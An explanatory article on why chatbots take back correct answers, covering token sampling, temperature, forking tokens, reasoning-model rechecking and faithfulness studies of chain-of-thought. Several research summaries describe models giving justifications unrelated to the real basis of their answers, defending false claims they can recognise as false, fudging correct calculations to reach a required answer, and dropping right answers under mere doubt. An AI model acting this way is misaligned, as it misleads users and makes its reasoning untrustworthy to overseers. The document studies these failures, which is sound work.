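# Why a chatbot may give a correct answer and then take it back

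## How a chatbot writes an answer and what counts as taking it back

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. These chatbots sometimes reach a correct answer and then withdraw it, in some cases when no one has objected or given them new information.

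In a simple invented example, a user asks a chatbot for the sum of 47, 38 and 16. The chatbot correctly answers 101, then says it will check the result. It writes that 47 plus 38 makes 85, and that 85 plus 16 makes 91. It then apologises for its earlier mistake and gives 91 as the corrected total. The only error in the reply is the carry it dropped during the check.

### Writing one token at a time

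A language model writes in tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. Before every token the model reads its context, which is all the text up to that point: the question, any earlier messages, and whatever the model itself has already written. From the context it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling (a setting called temperature makes the pick more or less random), adds it to the context and starts again. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse*, give the standard formula:

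$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the whole output of $T$ tokens, and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$. The probability of an output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and all earlier tokens. No factor in the product represents changing an earlier token, and once the software has picked a token, it stays in the context.

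This is enough to explain the invented reply. Suppose that after the words "85 plus 16 makes", the model gave most of the probability to 101 and a little to near misses such as 91, and the random pick fell on 91. The context then held two different totals, with an announced check between them. In the text that models learn from, a check that gives a different result from the first attempt is usually followed by a correction of the first attempt. An apology and a new total were therefore a likely continuation, even though no step had established which of the two sums was right.

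A model that writes in this way is called *autoregressive*, and *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) traces a class of errors to this way of writing. The model's earlier output becomes part of the input for its next prediction, so a mistake carries forward into later text. In the paper's example, a pen and a pencil cost $2.50 together, and the pen costs $2 less than the pencil. The prompt asks for the price of the pen first and the explanation second. The correct price is 25 cents, but the model must give a price before it has written any working, and it cannot change that price if the working leads to a different one.

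Unlike a person, who can delete a wrong figure before anyone sees it, a model can only add a correction after it, so both stay on the page. Wang and colleagues conclude that an early error cannot be rolled back and may spread through everything that follows. That seems too strong if it means that models never recover, because a written correction also enters the context, and later tokens depend on it just as they depend on the error. However, later tokens also depend on a mistaken correction. In the invented reply, the correct total stayed in the context to the end, but it did not help.

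Researchers have built models that can erase text, and the effort this took suggests that ordinary models have little ability to do so. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained two small models to write a special reset marker after starting an unsafe reply. The software then removed everything before the marker from what the user received. The removed text stayed in the model's context while it wrote the replacement, so it was deleted only for the user. *Reviser* (2026) gave small models a real delete action and planted wrong tokens in their text to test whether they would use it. A 100-million-parameter model that had learned the same writing procedure without practice at self-correction gave deletion a probability of zero in every test.

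Diffusion language models are a more basic exception. They start from a row of blanks and fill it in over several passes. *Multi-Turn Reflective Masking Elicits Reasoning in Mask Diffusion Models* (2026) contrasts their ability to change text in place with the forward-only writing of autoregressive models. However, *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) explains that in the plain version a filled position stays filled, and the model can revise it only if a further step turns it back into a blank. Most chatbots in wide use write autoregressively.

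### Reasoning and reply

If a model can use only what is in its context, it helps to write out the working before the answer. This written reasoning is called a chain of thought, and a reasoning model is trained to produce a long one before it replies. OpenAI, whose reasoning models power ChatGPT, tells developers to expect anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for a problem. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, explains that a model that answers in a single pass cannot do scratch work, check its answer or change its approach halfway.

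The model writes its reasoning and its reply by the same token-by-token process, but the user may see only the reply. OpenAI does not return the reasoning text. Anthropic never shows the raw reasoning either. Developers can ask Anthropic for a summary, which a different model writes, but recent Claude models return no reasoning text by default. A user may therefore receive a confident reply and be unable to tell that the model changed its answer several times before giving it.

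Hidden reasoning stays in the context while the model writes its reply, but whether it is still there when the user sends the next message depends on the model. Before GPT-5.6, OpenAI's default was to keep only the visible messages from earlier turns. From GPT-5.6 on, the default is to keep the reasoning too, and recent Claude models do the same. When a user asks an older model "are you sure?", the context contains its previous answer but not the hidden reasoning that preceded it.

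### Where a retraction can happen

A model makes a retraction when it withdraws an answer it has already reached. The retraction is harmful if a wrong answer replaces a correct one. Reopening is a wider term, because a model reopens an answer whenever it goes back to check or redo it, whether or not the answer changes.

Published papers use these words differently. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) use "retraction" only for a model's spontaneous and immediate admission that the answer it has just given is wrong. They exclude reasoning models and count an admission even if no better answer follows. In a typical test, they ask a model to name a politician born in New York City, supply the model's own wrong answer, Hillary Clinton, and let the model continue. The three models in the study seldom took such answers back, although each could give the correct birthplace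 when asked separately. The wider definition also includes withdrawing a correct answer, and withdrawing an answer later in the conversation or in reasoning that no user sees.

A retraction **inside the reasoning** happens before the reply begins. The model arrives at 101 in its chain of thought, keeps going, and replies with 91. Such cases can be hard to find because a chain of thought may not state an answer. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut a chain of thought after each step, added a fixed phrase that makes the model answer at once, and recorded the answer. Each forced answer shows what the model would have replied had it stopped there. They call it harmful overthinking when a forced answer is correct but the final one is wrong. If the final answer is still correct, the additional reasoning was merely verbose.

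A forced answer is weaker evidence than a written one because the model did not state it on its own, and on a multiple-choice question it may be right by luck. Caldarella and colleagues reply that they saw more losses on questions without a list of options, where lucky guesses should be rarer. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though it could still explain any single case.

Forced answers can also test how far a model's own words can move it. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) found that about 3.4% of one small model's chains were right early and wrong at the end. The experimenters also took 90 points at which the forced answer was correct and inserted a sentence at each in which the model appeared to admit an error and settle on a particular wrong answer. When forced to answer immediately afterwards, the model gave the correct answer in 32.2% of cases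 and the planted one in 64.4%. One false self-correction was usually enough to change the answer, at least for a model of that size when it had to answer immediately.

In a retraction **within the reply**, as in the invented exchange, the reader can see both the first answer and its withdrawal. A real example comes from questions about a seahorse emoji, which does not exist. In one reply that Futurism's *In Its Confusion* reproduces, ChatGPT says the emoji exists, offers a string of other animals, then presents a unicorn as the official seahorse and immediately takes that back. ChatGPT was right to retract these wrong answers, but the retractions piled up because it could not erase its failed attempts.

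A retraction **in a later turn** comes after the reply is complete and the user has written again. The new message may contain a real objection or only doubt. Researchers imitate a message that contains only doubt by sending the model its own answer with an instruction to reconsider. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, did this with 29 openly available models, giving them no search results, tools or hints about the right answer.

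### The four outcomes of reopening an answer

When a model reconsiders an answer, the answer can stay correct, stay wrong, change from correct to wrong, or change from wrong to correct. Zhang names each of these outcomes. *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026) counts all four for a model that answers questions about sound recordings and was trained to write phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me listen again". The researchers took 1,132 responses containing such a phrase, had another model identify the answer given just before it, and compared that answer with the final one.

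| Before | After | Name in Zhang | Responses in *Long Listening Thoughts* |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | correct preserved | 668 (59.0%) |
| right | wrong | harmful flip | 56 (4.9%) |
| wrong | right | helpful flip | 99 (8.7%) |
| wrong | wrong | persistent error | 309 (27.3%) |

In most of these responses, reopening the answer did not change whether it was correct. When it did, it fixed a wrong answer more often than it spoiled a correct one. But this is not a general rule. When Zhang had one 70-billion-parameter model reconsider its answers to yes-or-no reading questions, the model corrected 122 wrong answers and changed 159 correct ones to wrong ones.

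Much depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Let $A$ be the share of first answers that are correct, $H$ the share of correct answers that reopening spoils, and $R$ the share of wrong answers that it repairs. The change in accuracy is then

$$\Delta = (1 - A)\,R - A\,H$$

Suppose that, when a model rechecks its answers, it corrects 40% of the wrong ones and changes 5% of the correct ones to wrong ones. If half of its first answers are correct, rechecking all of them raises accuracy by 17.5 percentage points. If 95% are correct, rechecking lowers accuracy by 2.75 points, because there are few errors to correct and many correct answers to get wrong. The gains and losses balance when about 89% of first answers are correct. Rechecking can therefore help a weak model but make a strong one less accurate, unless the strong model also becomes better at leaving correct answers alone.

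So the same habit produces both the useful changes and the harmful ones. To reopen only its wrong answers, a model would have to know which ones are wrong. In *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, published in Communications of the ACM, Ryo Kamoi, who has surveyed research on self-correction, describes error detection as the bottleneck. The wording of a chain of thought does not separate good reopenings from bad ones. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed an 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning on puzzles and planning tasks as a tree, recording at each step which approaches could still succeed. In some cases, the model had a complete and correct solution but began searching elsewhere. But when an existing method used words like "alternatively" to flag premature changes of direction, half of the flagged steps abandoned an approach that had already failed. Suppressing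 such words would therefore have blocked sensible changes as often as mistaken ones.

### Five processes behind a reversal

Several quite different processes can produce a harmful retraction:

- Chance plays a part because the software samples each token, so a model that usually writes the right number will occasionally write a wrong one.
- A model may state an answer first and compose a post-hoc explanation for it afterwards, and the explanation can arrive somewhere else.
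- Training can leave a reasoning model with a habit of rechecking that does not depend on whether anything is wrong.
- Memorised text can override a calculation, so that a familiar phrase or number appears where the result of the working should stand.
- A model may defer to the user and give up a correct answer in response to doubt that contains no evidence.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on several of the failures involved. For example, a model may give a coherent justification that does not reflect the real basis of its answer, fail to detect that it has finished, or give a reply that contradicts the reasoning before it.

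More than one process can act in a single case. In the invented exchange, the chatbot may have announced a check out of trained habit and left out the carry by chance. If the user had written "are you sure?" after the first total, deference could have prompted the check instead, and the rest of the text might have been identical.

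## How chance in the choice of words can reverse an answer

Because of sampling, a model can keep a correct answer to a question in one run and take it back in another run of the same question. How often this happens depends on how much probability the model assigns to the wrong tokens and how much of the later text depends on the sampled token.

### From scores to probabilities

The model's probabilities for the next token come from scores, one for each token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax converts them:

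$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $T$ is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose only two tokens matter, "Yes" with a score of 2 and "No" with a score of 1. At temperature 1, "Yes" gets $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or about 73%, and "No" gets 27%. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gap between the scores, and the split becomes 88% to 12%. A temperature of 2 halves the gap, and the split becomes 62% to 38%. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software always takes the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

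Temperature changes how likely the model is to choose its most probable token, but not which token that is. A lower temperature makes the model choose that token more often, which helps if the token is correct but makes an error more likely if it is wrong.

The blog post *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground* describes a real case. A 2016 survey measured Mount Bartle Frere in Australia at 1,611 metres, but many websites still give the older figure of 1,622. After GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, had written "1,", it assigned "611" a probability of 75.3% and "622" a probability of 23.7%. By the formula, halving the temperature would cut the probability of the outdated figure to about 9%. The later GPT-4o assigned "611" a probability of 99.3%. In 500 runs at temperature 1, it wrote the correct height 494 times and the old one six times.

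### Forking tokens

A wrong token does more damage if later text builds on it, as the apology built on 91 in the invented reply. Researchers call a token a forking token if replacing it with another plausible one leads to a very different outcome.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, made an early systematic search for such tokens. They gave GPT-3.5 a few dozen questions from each of seven tasks and recorded one reply to each. At every position in a reply, they substituted each alternative token with a probability of at least 5% and had the model finish the text 30 times. A second model extracted the final answers, and the researchers looked for sudden changes in the distribution of answers from one position to the next. They found at least one such change in 63% of replies on a task of joining the last letters of names, 43% on exam questions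 and 27% on school mathematics, but in none on coin-flip puzzles.

One question required the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Until the model wrote the name Mia Sara, its continuations most often ended with the correct answer, Robin Tunney. After that, nearly all of them ended with Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. The model then placed her in a film she did not appear in, so its later text fitted the wrong name rather than the facts. This was not a retraction, because the model had never written the correct name, but a wrong token during a recheck can change the answer in the same way.

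Some forks were in less obvious places. In one mathematics problem, the correct answer, 21, was the most common outcome at first but then disappeared. Later, the most common answer was $3,528 if the model opened a bracket to add an unnecessary remark, and $504 if it did not.

With only 30 continuations per token, some apparent forks could be noise. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on two models of 8 billion parameters, with hundreds of continuations from each point. Most of the small jumps disappeared, but a few sharp forks remained. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that most choices of a single token matter little. At 500 positions selected because a small reasoning model was unusually uncertain about its next token, the best plausible token was on average 7.3 percentage points more likely than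 the worst to lead to a correct answer. Part of that gap may also be noise, because each token's chance was estimated from 128 continuations, with a standard error of up to 4.4 percentage points.

In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) study the rare tokens that sharply reduce a model's chance of answering correctly. They generated 64 continuations from each token position in 1,610 replies to mathematics problems, stopping early only when a reply looked beyond recovery. They found 709 tokens at which the share of correct continuations fell by at least 18 percentage points. One was a second 7 that the model wrote in place of a 3 while factoring 1,092. To test whether such tokens cause failures, they took wrong replies and restarted the model just before or just after the first such token. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics, 60% of the new attempts succeeded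 from just before the token and 23% from just after it.

A token the model is uncertain about is not always a fork. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model wavering between "company" and "company's", which makes no difference to the reasoning. The only way to tell which choices matter is to try the alternatives. In *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), 83% of the forks in competition mathematics came during or right after a key step, for instance halfway through an equation. The first word can also matter. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that a model's accuracy and length of reasoning changed considerably when its chain of thought began with "Let" or "To" instead of "Okay".

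### How small chances add up

For a reopening, the important token is often "Wait". In the small reasoning models that *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) examined, a step that began with this word was a reconsideration of earlier work more than 90% of the time. Suppose that a model has a probability $p$ of writing "Wait" after any given sentence. The probability that it does so at least once in $n$ sentences is

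$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If the chance $p$ of a reopening after any one sentence is 1% and the chain of thought has 200 sentences, the chance of at least one reopening is about 87%, and the average number is two. Most reopenings do no harm. But if the correct answer is there from the start and each reopening has a 5% chance of turning it into a wrong one, nearly one chain in ten will lose the correct answer at some point.

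Temperature has a large effect on these probabilities. If one other token holds the remaining 99%, halving the temperature reduces the probability of "Wait" from 1% to about 0.01%. The chance of at least one reopening in 200 sentences then falls from 87% to 2%. The drop would be smaller if many tokens shared the 99%.

The calculation assumes that all sentences are alike and independent, but real ones are not. A model is probably more likely to write "Wait" just after stating a result, and one "Wait" may lead to another. But Bigelow and colleagues found a similar build-up in real text. In the 2024 study, they estimated how likely GPT-3.5 was to finish a reply without picking a token that would greatly change the distribution of final answers. The average was between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. The true figures may be higher, since noise in a small sample can look like a change.

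### Different answers in different runs

Ordinary users can see the effect of chance by asking the same question twice. In *Unstable Intelligence* (2025), a study led from Washington State University, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from published business research was true or false. They asked each question ten times in identical words, using GPT-3.5 in 2024 and GPT-5 mini in 2025.

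| Result over ten runs | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| right every time | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| sometimes right, sometimes wrong | 19.8% | 13.2% |
| wrong every time | 13.9% | 13.9% |

Cicek and colleagues stress that in 2025 the model gave at least one wrong answer to more than a quarter of the questions. On about half of those questions it was wrong all ten times, so its answers were consistent, although the researchers present them as inconsistent. Much of this error seems to come from a tendency to agree with the statement. Even in 2025 the model was right on only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the research had not supported. Asking again, as the researchers advise managers to do, would expose many of the cases where the answers were mixed but none of the consistent errors.

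Each of the ten runs started without the other answers in its context, so a model can say "true" in one run and "false" in the next without taking back an answer within either run. A model that gives the same final answer in all ten runs may have reversed an earlier answer in each. The study shows that chance alone can change a final answer, but not how often it does so after the model has already reached the correct one.

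### When the retraction is the likely continuation

Chance cannot account for every reversal, because the most probable next token may be the one that starts a retraction. The software would then pick it even at temperature 0, where there is no randomness. This is a realistic possibility for reasoning models, whose training makes "Wait" a likely word. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, found that open reasoning models often repeat the same text over and over at low temperature or with greedy decoding, and that higher temperatures made this less common.

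A wrong fact can also be the most probable continuation. When the writer of the post about Mount Bartle Frere began the question by mentioning $1,622 in a bank account, GPT-4o's probability for the outdated height rose from 0.7% to 67.9%. At temperature 0, the model would then have given the wrong height every time. In a physics problem reported by Bigelow and colleagues, GPT-3.5 wrote an equation that works out to the correct answer, 8.9, but then gave a 54% probability to 9, the first token of the wrong answer 9.8, and 29% to 8. Greedy decoding also produced Mia Sara's name, so a random draw might have kept the right answer.

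Ko and colleagues measured how often the most damaging tokens resulted from chance. Depending on the model, between 38% and 82% of these tokens were the ones the model had rated most probable. The share that were less probable tokens, drawn by chance, fell from 62% in the smallest Llama model to 53% in the largest, and from 28% to 18% in the Qwen family. The share that the model had been almost certain to write grew with model size. These figures cover failures of all kinds, not only retractions, and the largest models had 8 billion parameters. If the trend holds for larger models, chance will explain a smaller share of their errors.

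### Testing for chance by running the model again

A single transcript cannot show whether a reversal was due to chance. To find out, one can return to the point at which the model had the correct answer, keep the text so far and the settings unchanged, and let it continue many times. If it reverses the answer in only 3% of the continuations, the original reversal was probably chance, and a majority vote over several runs would usually correct it. If it does so in 80%, the cause is more systematic, such as a trained habit or a misleading context, though the test does not identify which.

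Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, use a version of this procedure. They stop a chain of thought every 16 tokens, generate 16 continuations from each point, and record the most common final answer. If the correct answer still leads at the end but the actual reply is wrong, they call the failure a "stochastic miss", which is the clearest case of chance. In an "escape", the correct answer leads at the beginning but not at the end. In a "failed rescue", it takes the lead partway through and then loses it.

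The test's result depends heavily on where the reply restarts, because one unlucky token can make a reversal likely. If the invented reply restarts after "85 plus 16 makes", the model will usually write 101, and the reversal will look like an accident. If it restarts one token later, after 91, the model will apologize nearly every time, and the reversal will look systematic. It is therefore best to start right after the correct answer, then repeat the test from later points to see where the reversal becomes likely.

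The number of continuations matters too. If the true rate of reversal is $q$, an estimate from $n$ continuations has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

For a rate of 50%, the standard error is 12.5 percentage points with 16 continuations and about 6 points with 64. In a 2026 study, Bigelow and colleagues confirmed that the error in real data shrinks with the square root of the number of continuations. Sixteen continuations are enough to tell a rate of 3% from one of 80%, but they can miss a rare reversal. If a reversal has a 10% chance, none of the 16 will show it about 19% of the time.

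Even at temperature 0, a model that runs on a company's servers can give different answers to the same request. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change that order. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this small difference can change which one the model picks. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all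 1,000 texts were the same.

Rounding matters much less when the model is nearly certain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding had a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. At temperature 0, rounding could therefore change a close choice between keeping an answer and reopening it, but would be very unlikely to overturn a strong preference for either.

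## Answers stated first and explained afterwards

A chatbot can also reverse an answer without an unlucky draw. When it gives an answer first and then explains it, it works the question out twice, and the two results do not always agree.

### Two attempts at the same question

In another invented example, a user asks whether 97 is a prime number, and the chatbot correctly replies "Yes". To show why, it tries some small divisors and writes that 7 times 14 is 97. The product is 98, but the context now contains both the correct answer and an apparent proof against it.

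The model produced "Yes" in a single pass through its network, which involves the same limited amount of calculation whether the question is easy or hard. That may be enough to recognize 97 as prime, since lists of small primes are common in training text. The explanation is a new calculation that takes one pass per token. Each pass can use the results already written down, so the explanation can handle harder questions than the first answer could, but it also has more chances to go wrong. If an explanation has ten steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it will get all ten right only about 90% of the time.

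After the slip, the model may defend its first answer, perhaps by finding fault with the multiplication. It may also switch to "No" and call the "Yes" a typo, or leave the contradiction unresolved. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), which sets out rules for spotting contradictions in model responses, gives the example of a response that first identifies an artefact as a bronze *zun* and ends with "bronze *ding*" as its final answer, without withdrawing either.

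The model therefore loses a correct first answer only if the explanation reaches a wrong result and the model then sides with the explanation. Let $e$ be the chance that the explanation of a correct answer goes wrong, $c$ the chance that the explanation of a wrong answer comes out right, and $s$ the chance that the model sides with the explanation when the two disagree. If $s$ is the same in both cases, the share of correct answers that the model spoils is $H = es$, the share of wrong answers that it repairs is $R = cs$, and the earlier formula for the change in accuracy becomes

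$$\Delta = s\,[(1-A)\,c - A\,e]$$

If 90% of first answers are correct, $e$ is 5%, $c$ is 40% and $s$ is 80%, the model changes a correct answer to a wrong one on 3.6% of all questions and a wrong answer to a correct one on 3.2%. Raising $s$ increases both figures in proportion, so the net loss would grow. The explanations would have to improve for the loss to become a gain.

*Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) tested how a model responds to outside advice when its own first answer and reasoning are put back into its context. With these in context, the model gave up fewer correct answers after wrong advice, but it also corrected fewer wrong answers after correct advice.

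### Defending the first answer

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied what models do after a wrong first answer. They wrote 500 questions of each of three kinds, all meant to be too hard for a model to answer in a single pass: whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of 12 flights allows a trip between two cities. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and the more capable GPT-4 nearly always began their replies with "Yes" or "No".

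GPT-4 answered 83% of the questions wrongly and ChatGPT 60%, and every wrong answer came with a justification. In one case, GPT-4 replied that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 times 745, which is actually 9,685. In a separate session, GPT-4 correctly denied that 13 is a factor of 9,677. Overall, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false justifications when asked about them separately, and ChatGPT rejected 67%. Zhang and colleagues call it hallucination snowballing when a model makes false claims that fit an earlier mistake, although it can recognise those claims as false.

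The prime-number questions are weak evidence that GPT-4 could recognise its own errors. The right reply to "is 13 a factor?" was always "no", and GPT-4 already tended to answer "no", as it had wrongly done on 75% of the original questions. The flight questions are stronger evidence. GPT-4 first answered "yes" for 88% of the trips, though none was possible, and then rejected the false flights in 94% of those cases. A general tendency towards either answer could not produce both results.

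Random sampling does not explain the errors, because the models always chose the most probable token in the main runs, and higher temperatures made little difference. When the models were asked to think step by step, reasoning before answering, GPT-4's error rate fell to 4% and ChatGPT's to 9%.

In a few cases, Zhang and colleagues also saw GPT-4 acknowledge its mistake and revise the answer. But they looked only at explanations of wrong answers, so their study doesn't cover harmful retractions, which start from correct ones.

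Later work has confirmed that early mistakes matter but has questioned the reason. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) took 111 wrong answers to questions about obscure facts, replaced the first wrong fact in each and had the model rewrite the rest. With the correct fact in place, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But substituting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much, so the improvement did not depend on the replacement being true. When asked for the fact directly, the models gave it correctly in only two of the 111 cases, so most of these errors did not displace a correct answer the model could otherwise have given. This is compatible with the 2023 results, because a model can often reject a false justification even when it can't produce the right answer.

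The effect may grow with model size. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured it in long factual texts by open Qwen3 models. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the chance of an unsupported claim was 74% after a supported claim and 1.08 times as high after an unsupported one, which implies about 80%. In the model with 8 billion parameters, the chance was 29% after a supported claim and 1.71 times as high after an unsupported one, or about 50%. The larger model was still less likely to make a second mistake, but a first mistake raised its risk by much more. However, *PHRBench* (2026) found that larger models more often correct a false premise while reasoning, although they do not always reach the right answer afterwards.

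Models can also change a correct calculation to fit an answer. For *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026), researchers gave models a student's wrong answer and asked for reasoning that would lead to it. In one case, the model correctly derived 18, then changed the calculation without justification to reach the required 36. The researchers call this "correct-then-fudge". In an ordinary reply, the model isn't told which answer to reach, so it is probably less likely to change its reasoning to match the answer it gave first.

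### Siding with the explanation

The harmful case is when a model has the right answer and abandons it for a faulty explanation. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, come close to testing this directly. They gave five models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, four kinds of yes-or-no question, and trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. On three of the four tasks, the probes could usually predict the final answer before the model had written any reasoning. The probes did worst on logic puzzles, where writing out the reasoning helped the models most.

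For each model and task, the researchers then took 50 replies with correct answers and altered the reasoning. Replacing it with three dots changed no more than 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the answers seldom depended on the reasoning. The models changed their answers more often when the new reasoning contained a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer. On one task, spotting anachronisms in statements about history, every model changed more than half of its correct answers.

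So a model that can answer correctly on its own can still follow a wrong explanation in its context. However, the researchers planted these mistakes and designed them to imply the opposite answer. A model's own mistakes may affect its answer less, and the experiment does not measure how often they occur.

The answer can also influence the explanation. Cox and colleagues strengthened the internal signal for "yes" while a model was answering a sports question whose correct answer was "no". The model switched to "yes" and supported it with the claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

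### Forcing an answer at every step

A reasoning model writes its reasoning before its reply, which should prevent it from answering first and explaining afterwards. But if a probe can predict the answer in advance, the reasoning may be an explanation of an answer the model has already chosen. Researchers can look for the point at which the answer becomes fixed by cutting the reasoning short and forcing the model to answer.

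In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used an early version of the procedure on a model with 175 billion parameters. They collected chains of thought, most of them three to six sentences long, for eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each chain after every sentence, asked the model for an answer at each cut, and compared it with the answer after the whole chain. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

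In a second test, the researchers put a mistake into the model's chain of reasoning and let it continue. One problem asked what share of a population owned at least four televisions if 30% owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four. The model had correctly answered 7.2%. After they changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The question still included the original figures and listed 7.2% as an option.

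Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, applied the procedure to recent reasoning models, mainly four from the Qwen3 family with 4 to 30 billion parameters. After each sentence of a chain, they inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, followed by the opening words of a reply. Let $a_i$ be the forced answer after sentence $i$, and $a_0$ the answer with no reasoning at all. A chain of $n$ sentences then has the answer trajectory

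$$T = (a_0, a_1, \dots, a_n)$$

The last change comes between sentence $t^*$ and the next one, where

$$t^* = \max\{\, i : a_i \neq a_{i+1} \,\}$$

If the answer never changes, $t^*$ is set to −1. Nothing the model writes after the last change alters the forced answer.

The researchers used four tasks: answering multiple-choice questions, solving mathematics problems with short numerical answers, writing search queries, and choosing a tool from a list. They counted two search queries as the same answer if they were close enough in meaning. Their main finding is that the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, changed its answer in only 32% of queries and wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change.

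The results behind these averages differ greatly between tasks. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B before and after the researchers filtered out brief changes.

| Task | Queries | Answer changed: measured / filtered | Tokens after last change: measured / filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 1,000 | 41.4% / 33.0% | 555 / 867 |
| Numerical answer | 500 | 80.6% / 76.5% | 847 / 1,193 |
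| Search query | 1,000 | 46.5% / 37.0% | 148 / 107 |
| Choice of tool | 1,000 | 2.3% / 1.2% | 647 / 856 |

On mathematics, the answer changed in about three-quarters of cases. The choice of tool almost never changed, which lowers the average considerably. Without that task, the filtered average over all queries would be about 43%. Harder questions also produced more changes. On three difficult benchmarks, the filtered answer changed in 51% to 73% of cases, although between a third and two-thirds of the reasoning still came after the last change.

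### What smoothing does to the 32%

Forced answers often flicker. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B's answer changed 3.6 times per chain on average, and many of these changes lasted only a sentence or two. To remove them, Datta and colleagues accept a new answer only after it has appeared $k$ times in a row. With $k = 3$, the trajectory

$$C,\ C,\ C,\ B,\ C,\ C,\ D,\ D,\ D,\ D$$

keeps its move from C to D but loses the brief visit to B, so that three changes become one. Smoothing cut the average on multiple-choice questions from 3.6 changes to 0.6.

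The headline figures depend on this smoothing step. Weighted by the number of queries, the smoothed results average about 31%, close to the published 32%, while the unsmoothed results average about 37%. The 760-token figure changes more. Averaged over the four tasks, it is 756 with smoothing and 549 without, because a brief change of answer near the end of a chain counts as a late change unless the filter removes it.

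Smoothing suits the researchers' purpose, which was to find out how much reasoning a model could skip, but it is riskier for studying retractions. If the forced answer is correct until the last two sentences and then turns wrong, a filter with $k = 3$ will record no change, even though the model's actual reply is wrong. Some of the chains that show a change only without smoothing may contain harmful retractions like this, so the unsmoothed trajectories are the safer guide to how often an answer changes.

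### Whether the rest was only explanation

The title of the paper by Datta and colleagues makes two claims, and the data support "decide early" better than "explain later". Suppose a chatbot adds three numbers, gets 101, then adds them in a different order and gets 101 again. Every forced answer after the first total is 101, just as it would be if the rest of the text had no effect on the answer. But if the first total had been wrong, the second addition could have exposed the error. A trajectory records only what happened in one chain, so we cannot use it to distinguish a successful check from a mere explanation.

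An early forced answer does not mean that the model has finished working on the question. In Lanham and colleagues' view, whether reasoning comes before or after a settled conclusion does not determine whether it is faithful. *Drop the Act* (2026) likewise distinguishes when a forced answer becomes correct from whether the written steps caused the model's internal computation.

A better test is to change the later text and see whether the answer changes. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, using a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model on competition mathematics. They found the sentence where the model's confidence in its answer rose most sharply, altered some of the numbers before or after it, and then made the model answer again.

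| Numbers altered | Answers changed, text before the jump | Answers changed, text after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 39% | 5% |
| 50% | 73% | 28% |

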